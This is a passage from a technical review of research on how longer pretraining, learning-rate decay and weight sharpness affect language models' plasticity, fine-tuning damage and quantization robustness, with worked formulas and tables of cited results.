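They scored each copy by the area under its loss curve, which is smaller when the loss falls sooner. At first, more pretraining helped most models learn Vietnamese. Eventually it made every one of them learn it less well, and the smallest models reached that point first. The turning point followed a power law:

T = 1.3 × 10^(−5) × P^0.83

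P is the number of parameters, excluding those that encode the vocabulary, and T is the number of five-billion-token blocks. For a model with one billion parameters, the law gives about 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. That is close to where Springer and colleagues saw catastrophic overtraining in a model of similar size. For seven billion parameters, it gives about nine trillion tokens, fewer than Llama-3-8B received. But the nine-trillion figure is an extrapolation to a model 22 times larger than any in the experiment, and the fit was noticeably off even for some of the small models.

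Constant switching between languages could have caused the decline, so Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also trained models of the three smallest sizes on a steady mixture of all eight languages. These models lost plasticity too, though the 27-million-parameter model fell below its starting level later, after 475 billion tokens instead of 320 billion. Ordinary pretraining is much more like the steady mixture than like the constant switching.

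This is better evidence of lost plasticity than the falling exponent, since a lack of new material cannot explain it. It resembles the ossification that Hernandez and colleagues reported in small code models. But the effect was modest, and differences in how much each training language helps with Vietnamese were often large enough to hide it. The researchers had to smooth the curves to locate the turning points. They found no single cause. In some models, weights grew, many units in one layer became almost inactive, or attention spread over nearly all the text or narrowed to a few tokens, but none of these changes consistently tracked the decline.

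Plasticity depends on weight decay during pretraining as well as the number of tokens. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on 140 tokens per parameter with several strengths of weight decay. The usual strength gave the lowest pretraining loss, but three times that strength gave the best results after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks.

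### Features that pretraining leaves out

A different explanation holds that the pretrained network lacks something the new task needs, and that fine-tuning cannot supply it. Yang, Zhang and Bottou (2025), in *These Are Not All the Features You Are Looking For*, ask whether a network pretrained on a mixture of tasks can match one trained directly on a single task from that mixture. They write the network as

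f(X) = γ · φ(X)

where φ turns the input X into a list of features and γ holds the weights that a final linear classifier gives them. In the simplest kind of transfer, the developer freezes φ after pretraining and trains a new γ for the task.

Their counterexample has only two possible features, φ₁ and φ₂, and four kinds of input. Four tasks, P₁ to P₄, contain these inputs in different proportions, and the classifier must separate positive inputs from negative ones. The last column shows a pretraining mixture of 40% P₁, 10% P₂, and 25% each of P₃ and P₄. These shares are invented here for illustration.

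| Input (φ₁, φ₂) | Label | P₁ | P₂ | P₃ | P₄ | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, 0) | positive | 50% | 0% | 25% | 25% | 32.5% |
| (−1, 0) | positive | 0% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 17.5% |
| (0, +1) | negative | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| (0, −1) | negative | 25% | 25% | 0% | 50% | 25% |

Each task is easy by itself and needs one feature. In P₁, an input is positive if φ₁ is above 0.5, and in P₂ it is positive if φ₁ is below −0.5. P₃ and P₄ work the same way with φ₂, except that a large value marks a negative input.

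The mixture is harder because no straight line separates the two positive points from the two negative ones. The best linear classifier misclassifies the rarest point, here (−1, 0), and gets the other three right. One rule that does this is "positive if φ₁ is above 0.5", which doesn't use φ₂. Yang and colleagues argue that gradient training favours sparse solutions, so the network keeps φ₁ and never learns φ₂.

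The developer now freezes the features and trains a new classifier for P₃. With φ₁ alone, the negative input has the value 0 and the positive inputs have the values −1 and +1. No single threshold puts 0 on one side and both −1 and +1 on the other, so the classifier gets at least a quarter of P₃ wrong. A model trained directly on P₃ would have learned φ₂ and made no mistakes. More or better examples of P₃ would not help, even though P₃ and P₄ together made up half of the pretraining data.

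The argument holds only if the network still makes errors at the end of pretraining, since a network that classified the whole mixture correctly would have had to learn both features. Language models meet this condition because their loss never reaches zero. The restriction to two features is less realistic. A network that could also compute the square of φ₁ would solve the mixture and all four tasks with that feature alone.

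### Evidence from images and genomes

Yang and colleagues draw most of their evidence from earlier studies. In one experiment, image classifiers were trained on pictures containing a misleading cue that was 99% correlated with the correct label. Retraining the last layer on balanced data removed much of the harm, but accuracy reached only 94% on one dataset and 81% on another, compared with 97% and 90% for networks trained directly on balanced data. A missing feature would produce such gaps. Retraining the whole network might have narrowed them, however, so they show the limits of frozen features more than those of fine-tuning.

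In genomics, small networks without pretraining have matched or beaten large pretrained ones. On a broad set of tasks, a supervised workflow called DASHA produced models with about 10 million parameters and an average score of 0.761. The best pretrained model averaged 0.725, and another with 2.5 billion parameters averaged 0.697. But two other supervised networks averaged 0.694 and 0.680, below several of the pretrained models. DASHA's success may therefore be due more to its workflow than to features that pretraining missed.

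The strongest evidence comes from *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, which combined the features of four image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. On ImageNet, which all four were trained on, the combination scored 78.2% and a single network of equal size scored 77.6%. On iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, the combination scored 46.6% and the single network 37.3%. The features that a single run missed therefore mattered little on the original task but a lot on the new one.

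Yang and colleagues held computation roughly constant in their own experiment. One network trained for 450,000 steps scored 33.7% on iNaturalist, while five networks trained for 80,000 steps each, or 400,000 in total, scored 46.2% when joined. The joined network has five times as many parameters, which could explain part of the gain, although in the earlier study a larger single network did no better on iNaturalist than a small one. These results suggest that extra pretraining steps in a single run can be a poor way to gather features for later tasks. But the results all come from image classifiers, and a language model that predicts trillions of varied tokens can be expected to learn many more features than a classifier does.

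### Is fine-tuning close to linear?

Developers usually fine-tune more than the last layer, which might let the model learn a missing feature. Yang and colleagues answer that fine-tuning moves the weights so little that the network's output changes almost linearly with them:

f(X; w) ≈ f(X; w₀) + Σ (∂f/∂wⱼ) × (wⱼ − w₀ⱼ)

Here w₀ stands for the pretrained weights and w for the fine-tuned ones. Each derivative ∂f/∂wⱼ measures how much the output for input X would change if weight j changed slightly. Pretraining fixes these derivatives, so they act as features, and fine-tuning only sets how much of each to add. If the approximation holds, fine-tuning the whole network still amounts to training a linear classifier on fixed features.

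Even then, a model has one such feature for every weight, so a model like Llama-3-8B has eight billion, compared with two in the counterexample. A feature missing from the last layer might still be available as a combination of these. Yang and colleagues say the same shortage may arise in this larger set, but they do not demonstrate it.

*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) is the most direct test of linearity in language models. It fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small language model, on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class. Eight tasks consistently showed nearly linear behaviour, but the standard was lenient, requiring a linear approximation to recover only half of the improvement from fine-tuning. The linear behaviour also depended on phrasing the task as a missing word to fill in, as in pretraining. On classifying questions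 by type, with 16 examples per class, a linear method based on the pretrained features scored 56% and fine-tuning scored 80%. Linearity thus seemed to hold best on tasks that already resembled pretraining, which are the least likely to need a new feature.

Newer work suggests that the size of the update matters most for how well a linear approximation holds. *Dynamics Reveals Structure* (2026) found that a linear prediction closely tracked the effect of small and moderate updates to Qwen3-4B but broke down when the updates were ten times larger. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) reported small approximation errors in models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) added a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights. A strong penalty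 brought a 125-million-parameter model closer to its linear approximation, with little loss of accuracy unless the penalty was extreme. The model could therefore do well on those tasks while staying close to its pretrained weights.

Other results show that fine-tuning can do things a linear model cannot. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained models on artificial grammars, then fine-tuned them on only half of the rules. A linear approximation failed to reproduce how quickly the models stopped using the other half. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) proves that fine-tuning can teach a simple network a feature that pretraining missed while keeping the useful features the network already had.

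The bottleneck is therefore most plausible for short fine-tuning at a low learning rate, and least plausible for continued pretraining on billions of tokens, which can move the weights much further. The curation experiments with 10,000 examples and a few hundred updates are closer to short fine-tuning, but none measured how linear the fine-tuning was.

### Mixing scarce data into pretraining

If a finished model learns poorly from new material, a developer could introduce the material earlier. Specialised pretraining does this by mixing a small domain dataset into the general text from the start, repeating it many times, and then fine-tuning on the same dataset. Researchers tested the method in 2026 with a one-billion-parameter model and 200 billion tokens of pretraining. The three domain datasets covered chemistry, music in written notation, and mathematical proofs, with about 300 million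 tokens each. Domain data made up between 0.1% and 5% of pretraining, and at 5% the model trained on its dataset about 33 times. The comparison model trained on the domain data only in fine-tuning, where both models could repeat it until their loss on held-out text stopped improving.

Mixing the specialised data into pretraining lowered the final loss by 2.0% for music, 1.5% for proofs and 0.8% for chemistry. Specialised pretraining matched the best comparison model with 1.4 to 1.75 times fewer tokens. On proofs, the one-billion-parameter model outperformed a three-billion-parameter model that was trained on the proofs only during fine-tuning. It closed 81% of the gap to the larger model on music and 23% on chemistry. Accuracy on a multiple-choice version of MATH, a collection of competition problems, rose by up to six percentage points.

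With the full music dataset, the advantage also grew with longer pretraining. This would be expected if long pretraining made a model less receptive to new data, but it also gave the specialised model more passes over the music, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. The researchers instead favour the explanation that the surrounding general text keeps the model from memorising the domain data. Models fine-tuned on domain data alone began to overfit after about five passes. Mixing 10% or 20% of general text into fine-tuning slowed the overfitting but did not close the gap.

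Specialised pretraining helps less when the general text already covers the domain. In an English-to-Japanese translation experiment, its advantage fell from about 5% to 2% as the share of Japanese in the general text rose from 0.1% to 10%.

Adding the fine-tuning data to pretraining can also do harm when the dataset is very small. With three million tokens of music, even a 0.1% share of a 200-billion-token run means 67 passes over the data, and the model overfits before fine-tuning begins. With 30 million tokens, adding the music only in the last 20 billion tokens of pretraining worked better. Too large a share also causes overfitting in a long run. When the full music dataset made up 10% of the training mix, results were the best early on, but the loss on held-out music was rising after about 70 billion tokens of training.

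The method also requires a developer to pretrain a model instead of starting from an existing one. The researchers estimate that the smaller model's lower running costs would make up for the cost of pretraining only after it had processed about a trillion tokens in use.

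## How longer pretraining can make fine-tuning do more damage

Fine-tuning adjusts the same weights that hold what a model learned in pretraining, so it can damage old abilities while it teaches new ones. Springer and colleagues found that this damage grows as pretraining gets longer. If the damage grows faster than the base model improves, a model with more pretraining ends up worse after fine-tuning than one with less, an effect they call catastrophic overtraining.

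### OLMo-1B past its peak

Springer and colleagues took six published checkpoints of OLMo-1B, copies of the model saved during pretraining, from 0.04 to 3.1 trillion tokens. They fine-tuned each on Anthropic-HH, a set of 180,000 requests with preferred answers. They tried seven learning rates per checkpoint and kept the one that did best on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares two models' answers to the same request. They compared each model's answers with those of another fine-tuned OLMo-1B. These small models would have lost to GPT-4, the usual opponent, so often that the differences between them would hardly have shown.

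Before fine-tuning, more pretraining always gave better scores. After fine-tuning, the model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% worse on AlpacaEval than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and 2% worse on ARC, a set of school science questions. Its scores on these tests were about the same as those of a model pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens, half as many.

Performance also fell after fine-tuning on TULU, another instruction dataset. When the researchers instead trained the checkpoints to answer questions about images, scores on image tests kept improving with longer pretraining, but the harm appeared in other abilities. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the models with the most pretraining ended up worse than earlier checkpoints.

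This is weak evidence for a general rule, because only one of the six checkpoints lies beyond the peak. All six also come from one pretraining run whose learning rate fell over time, so the last checkpoint differs from the others in learning rate as well as in number of tokens.

The researchers found no such fall in a seven-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but this was a much milder test. The model saw at most about 430 tokens per parameter, whereas OLMo-1B peaked at roughly 2,500. The larger model would need about 17 trillion tokens to reach the same ratio. Llama-3-8B is also below that ratio, while Qwen3-0.6B is far above it. Nobody has established that this ratio determines where the decline begins, but the 7B result does not show that larger models avoid the decline.

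### Adding noise to small models

To separate the effect of the number of tokens from that of the learning rate, Springer and colleagues pretrained models with 15, 30 and 90 million parameters. They trained each model in its own run on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text, lowering the learning rate to zero by the end. At 128 billion tokens, the 30-million-parameter model had received more than 4,000 tokens per parameter.

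Their first test used no fine-tuning data. They added random noise to the pretrained weights:

new weight = pretrained weight + γ × random number

The constant γ sets the strength of the noise. The researchers scaled the random numbers to the typical size that each layer's weights had before pretraining, so models of the same size received equally strong noise regardless of how long they had been pretrained. They then measured how much the noise raised perplexity on web text. At every noise level, perplexity rose more for models with more pretraining, an effect called progressive sensitivity.

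Perplexity after adding noise is the base model's perplexity plus the damage. Early in pretraining, the base model improves quickly and the damage is small, so the total falls. Later, the base model improves slowly while the damage keeps growing, so the total starts to rise. Plotting this total against the number of pretraining tokens gives a U-shaped curve. The curve turned upwards earlier with stronger noise, and with weak noise it may do so only after very long pretraining.

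### Three ways the best learning rate can change

Fine-tuning every model at the same learning rate produced the same U-shaped curve. The learning rate plays the role of γ here, because the distance the weights moved was roughly proportional to the learning rate and hardly depended on the length of pretraining. At high learning rates, even perplexity on the fine-tuning task eventually got worse with more pretraining.

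In practice, a developer would choose the learning rate separately for each model. When Springer and colleagues chose the rate that gave the best result on the fine-tuning task, the effect of very long pretraining depended on the dataset. The table shows, for each dataset, whether it eventually made the fine-tuned 30-million-parameter model worse.

| Fine-tuning data | Worse on the task itself | Worse on web text |
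|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | no | yes |
| StarCoder-Python (code) | no | yes |
| SIQA (questions about social situations) | no | no |
| MR (sentiment of film reviews) | no | yes |
| RTE (whether one text implies another) | yes | yes |
| TREC (types of question) | yes | no |

The researchers explain these differences by how the best learning rate changes as pretraining gets longer. A standard approximation makes the trade-off concrete. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, write the damage to the pretraining loss as

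damage ≈ ½ × (distance moved)² × curvature

where curvature measures how steeply the loss bends upwards in the direction of the move. Suppose that longer pretraining makes the curvature four times as high, and that the distance is proportional to the learning rate.

- If the best learning rate stays the same, the damage quadruples. Performance on both the new task and the old abilities can eventually decline.
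- If the best rate falls slowly, say by a quarter, the damage still more than doubles. The model may keep getting better at the new task while its old abilities suffer.
- If the best rate falls by half or more, the damage does not grow, and both can keep improving.

The approximation is accurate only for small changes to the weights. When Springer and colleagues checked it on three of their models, larger changes, including actual fine-tuning, left the loss well above the value predicted from the curvature. Sharpness therefore explains only part of progressive sensitivity.

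A high learning rate damages a model's old abilities. A developer can protect them by choosing a rate below the best one for the new task, but the model then learns the task less well. This tradeoff is one way a model can be both hard to improve and easy to harm.

### Why each new feature adds a weak point

Springer and colleagues also proved that catastrophic overtraining occurs in a simple two-layer network. Each layer is a d × d table of weights, and the network multiplies its input by one table and then the other. In pretraining, it learns a fixed rule that also multiplies the input by a d × d table. The rule has d independent features, each with a strength σ (a singular value of the rule's table). Training that starts from very small weights learns these features one at a time, strongest first, and learning each one lowers the loss by σ².

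Now add independent noise with standard deviation γ to every weight. The network stores a feature of strength σ as √σ in each layer, and the √σ in one layer multiplies the noise in the other. On average, this adds dγ²σ to the loss for each of the two layers. Learning the feature therefore changes the loss of the noisy network by

2dγ²σ − σ²

The first term is the damage through the new direction, and the second is the benefit of knowing the feature. The noisy network gets worse if 2dγ² is greater than σ. With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, 2dγ² = 2 × 100 × 0.0025 = 0.5, so the network gets worse if σ is below 0.5.

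| Strength of the new feature | Change in loss without noise | Damage from noise | Net change with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −4 | +1 | −3 |
| 1 | −1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.6 | −0.36 | +0.3 | −0.06 |
| 0.4 | −0.16 | +0.2 | +0.04 |

All four features help without noise, but with noise the fourth and every weaker feature after it do more harm than good. A feature's benefit shrinks with the square of its strength while its damage shrinks only in proportion to its strength, so the net harm comes from the weak features learned late in pretraining. Doubling γ to 0.1 raises the threshold to 2, at which point the strongest feature brings no net gain and all the others do net harm. This fits the pattern the researchers saw, in which the turning point came earlier when the noise was stronger.

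Fine-tuning moves the weights in a particular direction instead of at random. In the theory, the new task uses the same features as pretraining but at different strengths. Fine-tuning can change the strength of a feature the network has learned, from σ_pre to σ_ft, but cannot create a missing one. On the pretraining task, a learned feature then causes an error of (σ_ft − σ_pre)², while a missing feature causes an error of σ_pre². A learned feature therefore causes more error than a missing one if fine-tuning more than doubles its strength. If this is true of every feature the network has yet to learn, more pretraining makes the fine-tuned network steadily worse at the pretraining task.

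### What regularisation buys and costs

A developer can limit the damage with regularisation, here a penalty on moving away from the pretrained weights. With a penalty of strength λ, fine-tuning brings a learned feature to

(σ_ft + λσ_pre) / (1 + λ)

If a feature has strength 0.4 in pretraining and 1 in the new task, fine-tuning without a penalty raises it to 1, and the error on the pretraining task is 0.6² = 0.36. If the network had never learned the feature, the error would have been only 0.4² = 0.16. With a penalty of λ = 1, the strength stops at 0.7 and the pretraining error is 0.09, which is lower than if the feature had never been learned. But the error on the new task is also 0.09, when it would have been zero without the penalty. Springer and colleagues proved that a stronger penalty can delay the turning point but always reduces performance on the new task.

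The theory explains only the damage to old abilities. Without a penalty, longer pretraining always helps this network with the new task, because it gives fine-tuning more features to adjust. So the theory cannot explain why OLMo-1B also got worse on AlpacaEval, or why the small models got worse on RTE and TREC. It also rules out learning new features during fine-tuning, although other researchers have shown that simple nonlinear networks can do this.

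### When the choice of dataset matters more

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, found that the choice of instruction dataset mattered more as pretraining got longer. They took successive checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, a newer model than OLMo-1B, and fine-tuned two versions of each, one on Anthropic-HH and the other on data from AlpacaFarm. A judge model then compared the two versions on AlpacaEval. The Anthropic-HH version's win rate fell from 14% to 9% with longer pretraining.

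Both versions in each comparison started from the same checkpoint, so the widening gap must come from how fine-tuning on the two datasets changed that checkpoint. Longer pretraining also lowered the Anthropic-HH versions' loss on further examples from that dataset, but their loss on similar requests from AlpacaFarm stopped improving or rose.

Li and colleagues connect this to the geometry of the base model's representations, meaning how its hidden states vary from one text to another. They measured the effective rank, roughly the number of directions in which the hidden states vary:

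effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of the variation that lies along direction i. If the variation is spread evenly over 100 directions, the effective rank is 100, and if nearly all of it lies along one direction, the effective rank is close to 1. The effective rank rose over the same checkpoints where the win rate fell. The researchers describe their findings as mainly correlational, so the extra directions may not cause the model's greater sensitivity to the choice of dataset.

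Progressive sensitivity offers a simpler explanation. Fine-tuning a model separately on two datasets produces two different sets of weights, and after longer pretraining, the same distance between them may make a larger difference to the model's answers. Consistent with this, *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) found that adding noise to the weights of five public models changed their predictions more at late checkpoints than at early ones.

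The win-rate result comes from one small model and one pair of datasets, Anthropic-HH and AlpacaFarm, which differ in origin and style. Most curation experiments, including those by Xia and colleagues, instead compare selections from the same pool, which are likely to teach a model similar things. Longer pretraining could therefore reduce the benefit of picking the best examples from a good pool while increasing the harm from using the wrong pool. The choice among RDS+ selections also made a larger difference to Llama 3.1 8B than to the less heavily pretrained Llama 2 7B, which suggests that a poor choice can still do substantial damage. The same reasoning would apply to a dataset with a few bad examples.

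### Later tests

In *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026) repeated the OLMo-1B experiment on Anthropic-HH and TULU, with three runs for each setting. With ordinary fine-tuning, performance again fell at the later checkpoints. The original result is therefore unlikely to have been due to chance in fine-tuning, but the checkpoints came from the same pretraining run, so this is not evidence from a second overtrained model.

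They also tried a gradual switch from pretraining to fine-tuning, in which the model minimises a blend of the two losses:

loss = (1 − α) × pretraining loss + α × fine-tuning loss

The weight α on the new data rises steadily from 0 to 1 at the start of fine-tuning, and after that the model trains on the new data alone. With this method, performance held steady or rose with longer pretraining, and the best result on TULU came from the final checkpoint. Replay, which mixes a fixed share of pretraining text into the data throughout fine-tuning, also reduced the damage. The final checkpoint was therefore still a good starting point, and the abrupt change of data seems to have caused much of the harm. Replay is a choice of training data, and here it mattered most for the models with the most pretraining. Both methods require the original pretraining text or a good substitute, which a team that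 downloads someone else's model may not have.

Watts and colleagues found progressive sensitivity again in models with 20 to 150 million parameters and up to 192 billion pretraining tokens. To test whether a better learning rate would avoid the problem, they fine-tuned each model at many rates and, among the runs that reached a given loss on the new task, looked for the one with the least damage. For code, music and mathematics, even this minimum damage eventually grew as the base model improved. Fine-tuning on code raised the pretraining loss of a 60-million-parameter model with 192 billion tokens of pretraining by about 0.5. A different pretraining method cut that increase to about 0.1, so the damage depends on more than the amount of pretraining data. Three of the researchers also worked on the original study, so this one is not fully independent.

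*EvoLM* separately tested one-billion-parameter models, each of which completed its own learning-rate schedule. After pretraining, the models trained on mathematics and then underwent supervised fine-tuning. *EvoLM* reports that some of their final scores on other kinds of reasoning were lower with 320 billion tokens of pretraining than with 160 billion, but the differences were small and depended on the measure.

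| Measure | 160 billion tokens | 320 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One answer per problem | 23.8% | 25.3% |
| Most common of 16 answers | 25.6% | 24.8% |
| At least one of 16 answers correct | 55.3% | 54.4% |

On mathematics, all three measures improved. After a further round of reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, the falls in the last two rows grew to 1.7 and 2.3 points. At 320 tokens per parameter, these falls are at most a weak sign of catastrophic overtraining. The study also included models with four billion parameters, but its comparison of their fine-tuned versions stops at 160 billion tokens, where they were still improving strongly.

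Even if overtraining makes fine-tuning more harmful, it can still be the best use of a computing budget. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) compared overtrained models with larger ones trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, all with fewer than a billion parameters. Every model had the same amount of computation for answering, so a model half the size could make twice as many attempts at each problem. The overtrained models performed better and kept their advantage after supervised fine-tuning, although they were harder to fine-tune. The study compared different ways of using a computing budget, so it does not contradict the finding that more pretraining can make a given model worse.

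None of these later studies settles what happens in large models. Rofin and colleagues included a model with eight billion parameters in their noise measurements, but most of their fine-tuning experiments used models with one to three billion. In those experiments, fine-tuning at a high learning rate damaged later checkpoints more. They attribute this more to the falling learning rate during pretraining than to the number of tokens.

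## Whether the training recipe, not the amount of data, makes models fragile

Developers typically raise the learning rate briefly at the start of pretraining and then lower it, because a low rate at the end gives a better base model. A checkpoint trained on more tokens has therefore usually also reached a lower learning rate, so comparing the OLMo-1B checkpoints cannot separate the effect of more tokens from that of the falling rate. Rofin and colleagues argue that the falling rate causes most of the harm. If they are right, a developer could keep adding pretraining data and avoid catastrophic overtraining by changing the learning-rate schedule.

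Two learning-rate schedules are common. Cosine decay lowers the rate smoothly over the whole run, so the rate and the number of tokens change together. Warmup-stable-decay holds the rate constant for most of the run and lowers it only in a short final phase, so models trained this way can be used to study the effect of more tokens at a constant rate.

### What the same change costs in a sharper model

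Let w stand for the pretrained weights and Δ for the change that fine-tuning makes to them. If the change is small, the pretraining loss afterwards is approximately

L(w + Δ) ≈ L(w) + g·Δ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ

Here g is the gradient and H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how the slope changes from point to point. The gradient is small after long pretraining, so the last term dominates. That term is the damage formula given earlier, ½ × (distance moved)² × curvature.

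Suppose fine-tuning moves the weights a distance of 0.2 in some direction. If the curvature in that direction is 5, the loss rises by ½ × 0.2² × 5 = 0.1. If the curvature is 15, the same change raises the loss by 0.3.

Researchers usually summarise sharpness by the curvature in the most curved direction (the largest eigenvalue of H) or the total curvature over all directions (its trace). These summaries are only a rough guide because fine-tuning may follow neither the most curved direction nor an average one. For large changes, the approximation can also overestimate or underestimate the damage. Unlike Springer and colleagues, Watts and colleagues usually found less damage than it predicted when they fine-tuned 60-million-parameter models on code, and the error was larger after longer pretraining.

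### From a falling learning rate to forgetting

The learning rate limits how sharp a model can become. Take a single direction with curvature h, in which the weights lie a distance x from the bottom of a valley. One step of gradient descent at learning rate η changes that distance to

(1 − ηh) × x

If the curvature h is greater than 2/η, where η is the learning rate, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last and the weights leave the valley. At a learning rate of 0.1 the limit is 20, and a curvature of 30 makes the distance from the minimum double at every step. At a learning rate of 0.01 the limit is 200, and the weights can settle in the same valley. Cohen and colleagues (2021) found that when networks are trained by gradient descent, the curvature tends to rise until it reaches this limit and then hover around it. Lowering the learning rate raises the limit, so the curvature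 can rise again.

Language models train on random batches with a more complicated update rule, so the exact limit may not apply to them. Rofin and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the noise measurements on five public models. They had checked on a 14-million-parameter model that sensitivity to noise closely tracked true sharpness. Two of the five models, SmolLM3 and the eight-billion-parameter Apertus, used a warmup-stable-decay schedule. Their sharpness stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply once the rate fell.

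To see how sharpness leads to forgetting, the researchers first varied the fine-tuning learning rate. They fine-tuned four one-billion-parameter models on Anthropic-HH at several rates and compared them at points where they had the same training loss. The models trained at higher rates scored lower on six general tests, and their hidden states had turned further away from those of the base model.

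The researchers explain this by what happens within one step. As a step gets longer, the drift in hidden states grows roughly in proportion, but the loss falls by less and less. A simple curve shows the effect. If a step of length s lowers the fine-tuning loss by gs − ½hs², where g is now the slope along the step, the drift for each unit of loss removed is proportional to

s / (gs − ½hs²) = 1 / (g − ½hs)

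When g = 1, the ratio depends only on the product of the curvature h and the step length. With h = 1, a step of 0.2 gives a ratio of 1.1 and a step of 1 gives a ratio of 2. With h = 5, a step of 0.2 also gives a ratio of 2. A sharper model fine-tuned at a low learning rate should therefore drift as much as a flatter one fine-tuned at a high rate. Rofin and colleagues kept the fine-tuning rate fixed and started from later checkpoints of OLMo-1B, and the effect resembled that of a higher rate.

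This fits the earlier finding that late checkpoints suffer more damage. When the researchers fine-tuned successive checkpoints of SmolLM3 for 500 steps each, forgetting and hidden-state drift both jumped at the point where the pretraining learning rate began to fall. The drift had been constant until then.

The researchers acknowledge that the timing, though striking, is only a correlation. Their one direct intervention failed to show a causal effect. They continued SmolLM3's pretraining for 2,000 steps, about four billion tokens, with and without lowering the learning rate over the second half. Sharpness was similar in both runs and, if anything, fell slightly. They suspect that the run was too short or that switching to a different text collection disturbed it.

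The measure of forgetting also has a weakness, because it is the drop from the base model's score, which learning-rate decay usually raises. Part of the larger drop could be fine-tuning undoing the gain from decay, in which case the final model would be no worse than one trained without decay. Settling this requires comparing the models' scores after fine-tuning.

### Rounding the weights

Quantization stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory. With four bits, a weight can take only 16 values within its group, and with three bits only eight. Rounding to those values changes the weights without any new data or task, so researchers can use it to test fragility separately from the choice of fine-tuning examples. In 2024, Kumar and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues both concluded that quantization does more damage to models trained on more tokens.

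Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) challenged that conclusion in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*. They quantized hundreds of checkpoints from six families of open models, with up to 32 billion parameters and trained on up to 15 trillion tokens. In SmolLM3, the damage from quantization rose early in training, stayed roughly level until about 10 trillion tokens, and then rose sharply as the learning rate fell. In the OLMo 2 models, it grew gradually during cosine decay and sharply during a steep final decay.

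In a controlled test, the researchers trained a model with 160 million parameters at a constant learning rate. They branched off separate decay phases after 12, 28, 46, 64 and 82 billion tokens, plus one that ended at 100 billion. Four-bit quantization did comparable damage to all the finished models, although the longest run had more than eight times as many tokens as the shortest. With cosine decay, damage increased with the number of tokens, as in the earlier studies. A model with 70 million parameters became more fragile with more tokens under both schedules, but more slowly under the constant-then-decay schedule (warmup-stable-decay) than under cosine decay.

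Tripling the peak learning rate from 0.001 to 0.003 also reduced the damage from quantization, while the loss before quantization stayed similar. Averaging recent checkpoints from the constant phase produced a model that was worse at full precision than the models with a decay phase, but matched or beat them after three-bit quantization.

The learning-rate schedule does not explain all of the damage, which rose slightly even at a constant learning rate. In SmolLM3, the damage fell after training on longer texts and rose again after further training on reasoning. Quantization is also an imperfect stand-in for fine-tuning, because it rounds each weight, while fine-tuning pushes the weights in a consistent direction. Still, these experiments separate the effect of token count from that of the schedule better than the OLMo-1B checkpoints can, and the schedule had the larger effect.

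### Pretraining without learning-rate decay

If learning rate decay makes models fragile, a model pretrained without it should do better after fine-tuning, even though it starts out worse. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Pre-Training LLM Without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, using models with one and eight billion parameters. They compared a constant learning rate with three forms of decay, then fine-tuned every model on instruction data, choosing the best fine-tuning rate for each. Some models also went through mid-training, a shorter stage on selected high-quality text.

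The table compares the constant-rate models with the best decayed model on each measure. A positive difference is worse for loss but better for score.

| Model and training | Base-model loss | Base-model test average | Average after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | +0.071 | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8 billion parameters | +0.127 | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1 billion, with mid-training | +0.062 | −0.1 | +0.8 |
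| 8 billion, with mid-training | +0.102 | −2.1 | +1.1 |
| 1 billion, 2 trillion tokens | +0.048 | −1.5 | +0.7 |
| 1 billion, 2 trillion tokens, then 500 billion of mid-training | +0.055 | −0.3 | +1.4 |

The gains are small, and a gain of 0.3 points could easily be due to chance. But the constant learning rate came first after fine-tuning in all six comparisons, each against at least six alternatives, which is very unlikely to be chance. The clearest reversal is in the eight-billion-parameter models with mid-training. Decaying the learning rate only during mid-training gave the best base model, 2.1 points ahead of the model with no decay, but after fine-tuning it was 2.5 points behind that model.

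These are final scores, so the decayed models don't look worse merely because they had more to lose. Yano and colleagues also found that decay made the one-billion-parameter models two to three times as sharp, measured by the trace of the Hessian. Sharper models tended to score lower after fine-tuning, with a correlation of −0.71, but with only seven models, a correlation that strong would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

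The run with two trillion tokens is the most relevant to overtraining because its 2,000 tokens per parameter come close to the roughly 2,500 at which OLMo-1B peaked. It shows that learning-rate decay still hurts after long pretraining. However, it compares schedules at only one token count, so it cannot show whether longer pretraining at a constant learning rate would also eventually make the fine-tuned model worse.

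### Training for flatness

A more direct test is to make the model flatter on purpose. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) does this by looking for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. At each step it first moves the weights a short distance ρ uphill, in the direction of the gradient g, and calculates a new gradient there:

gradient used = gradient at (w + ρ × g / length of g)

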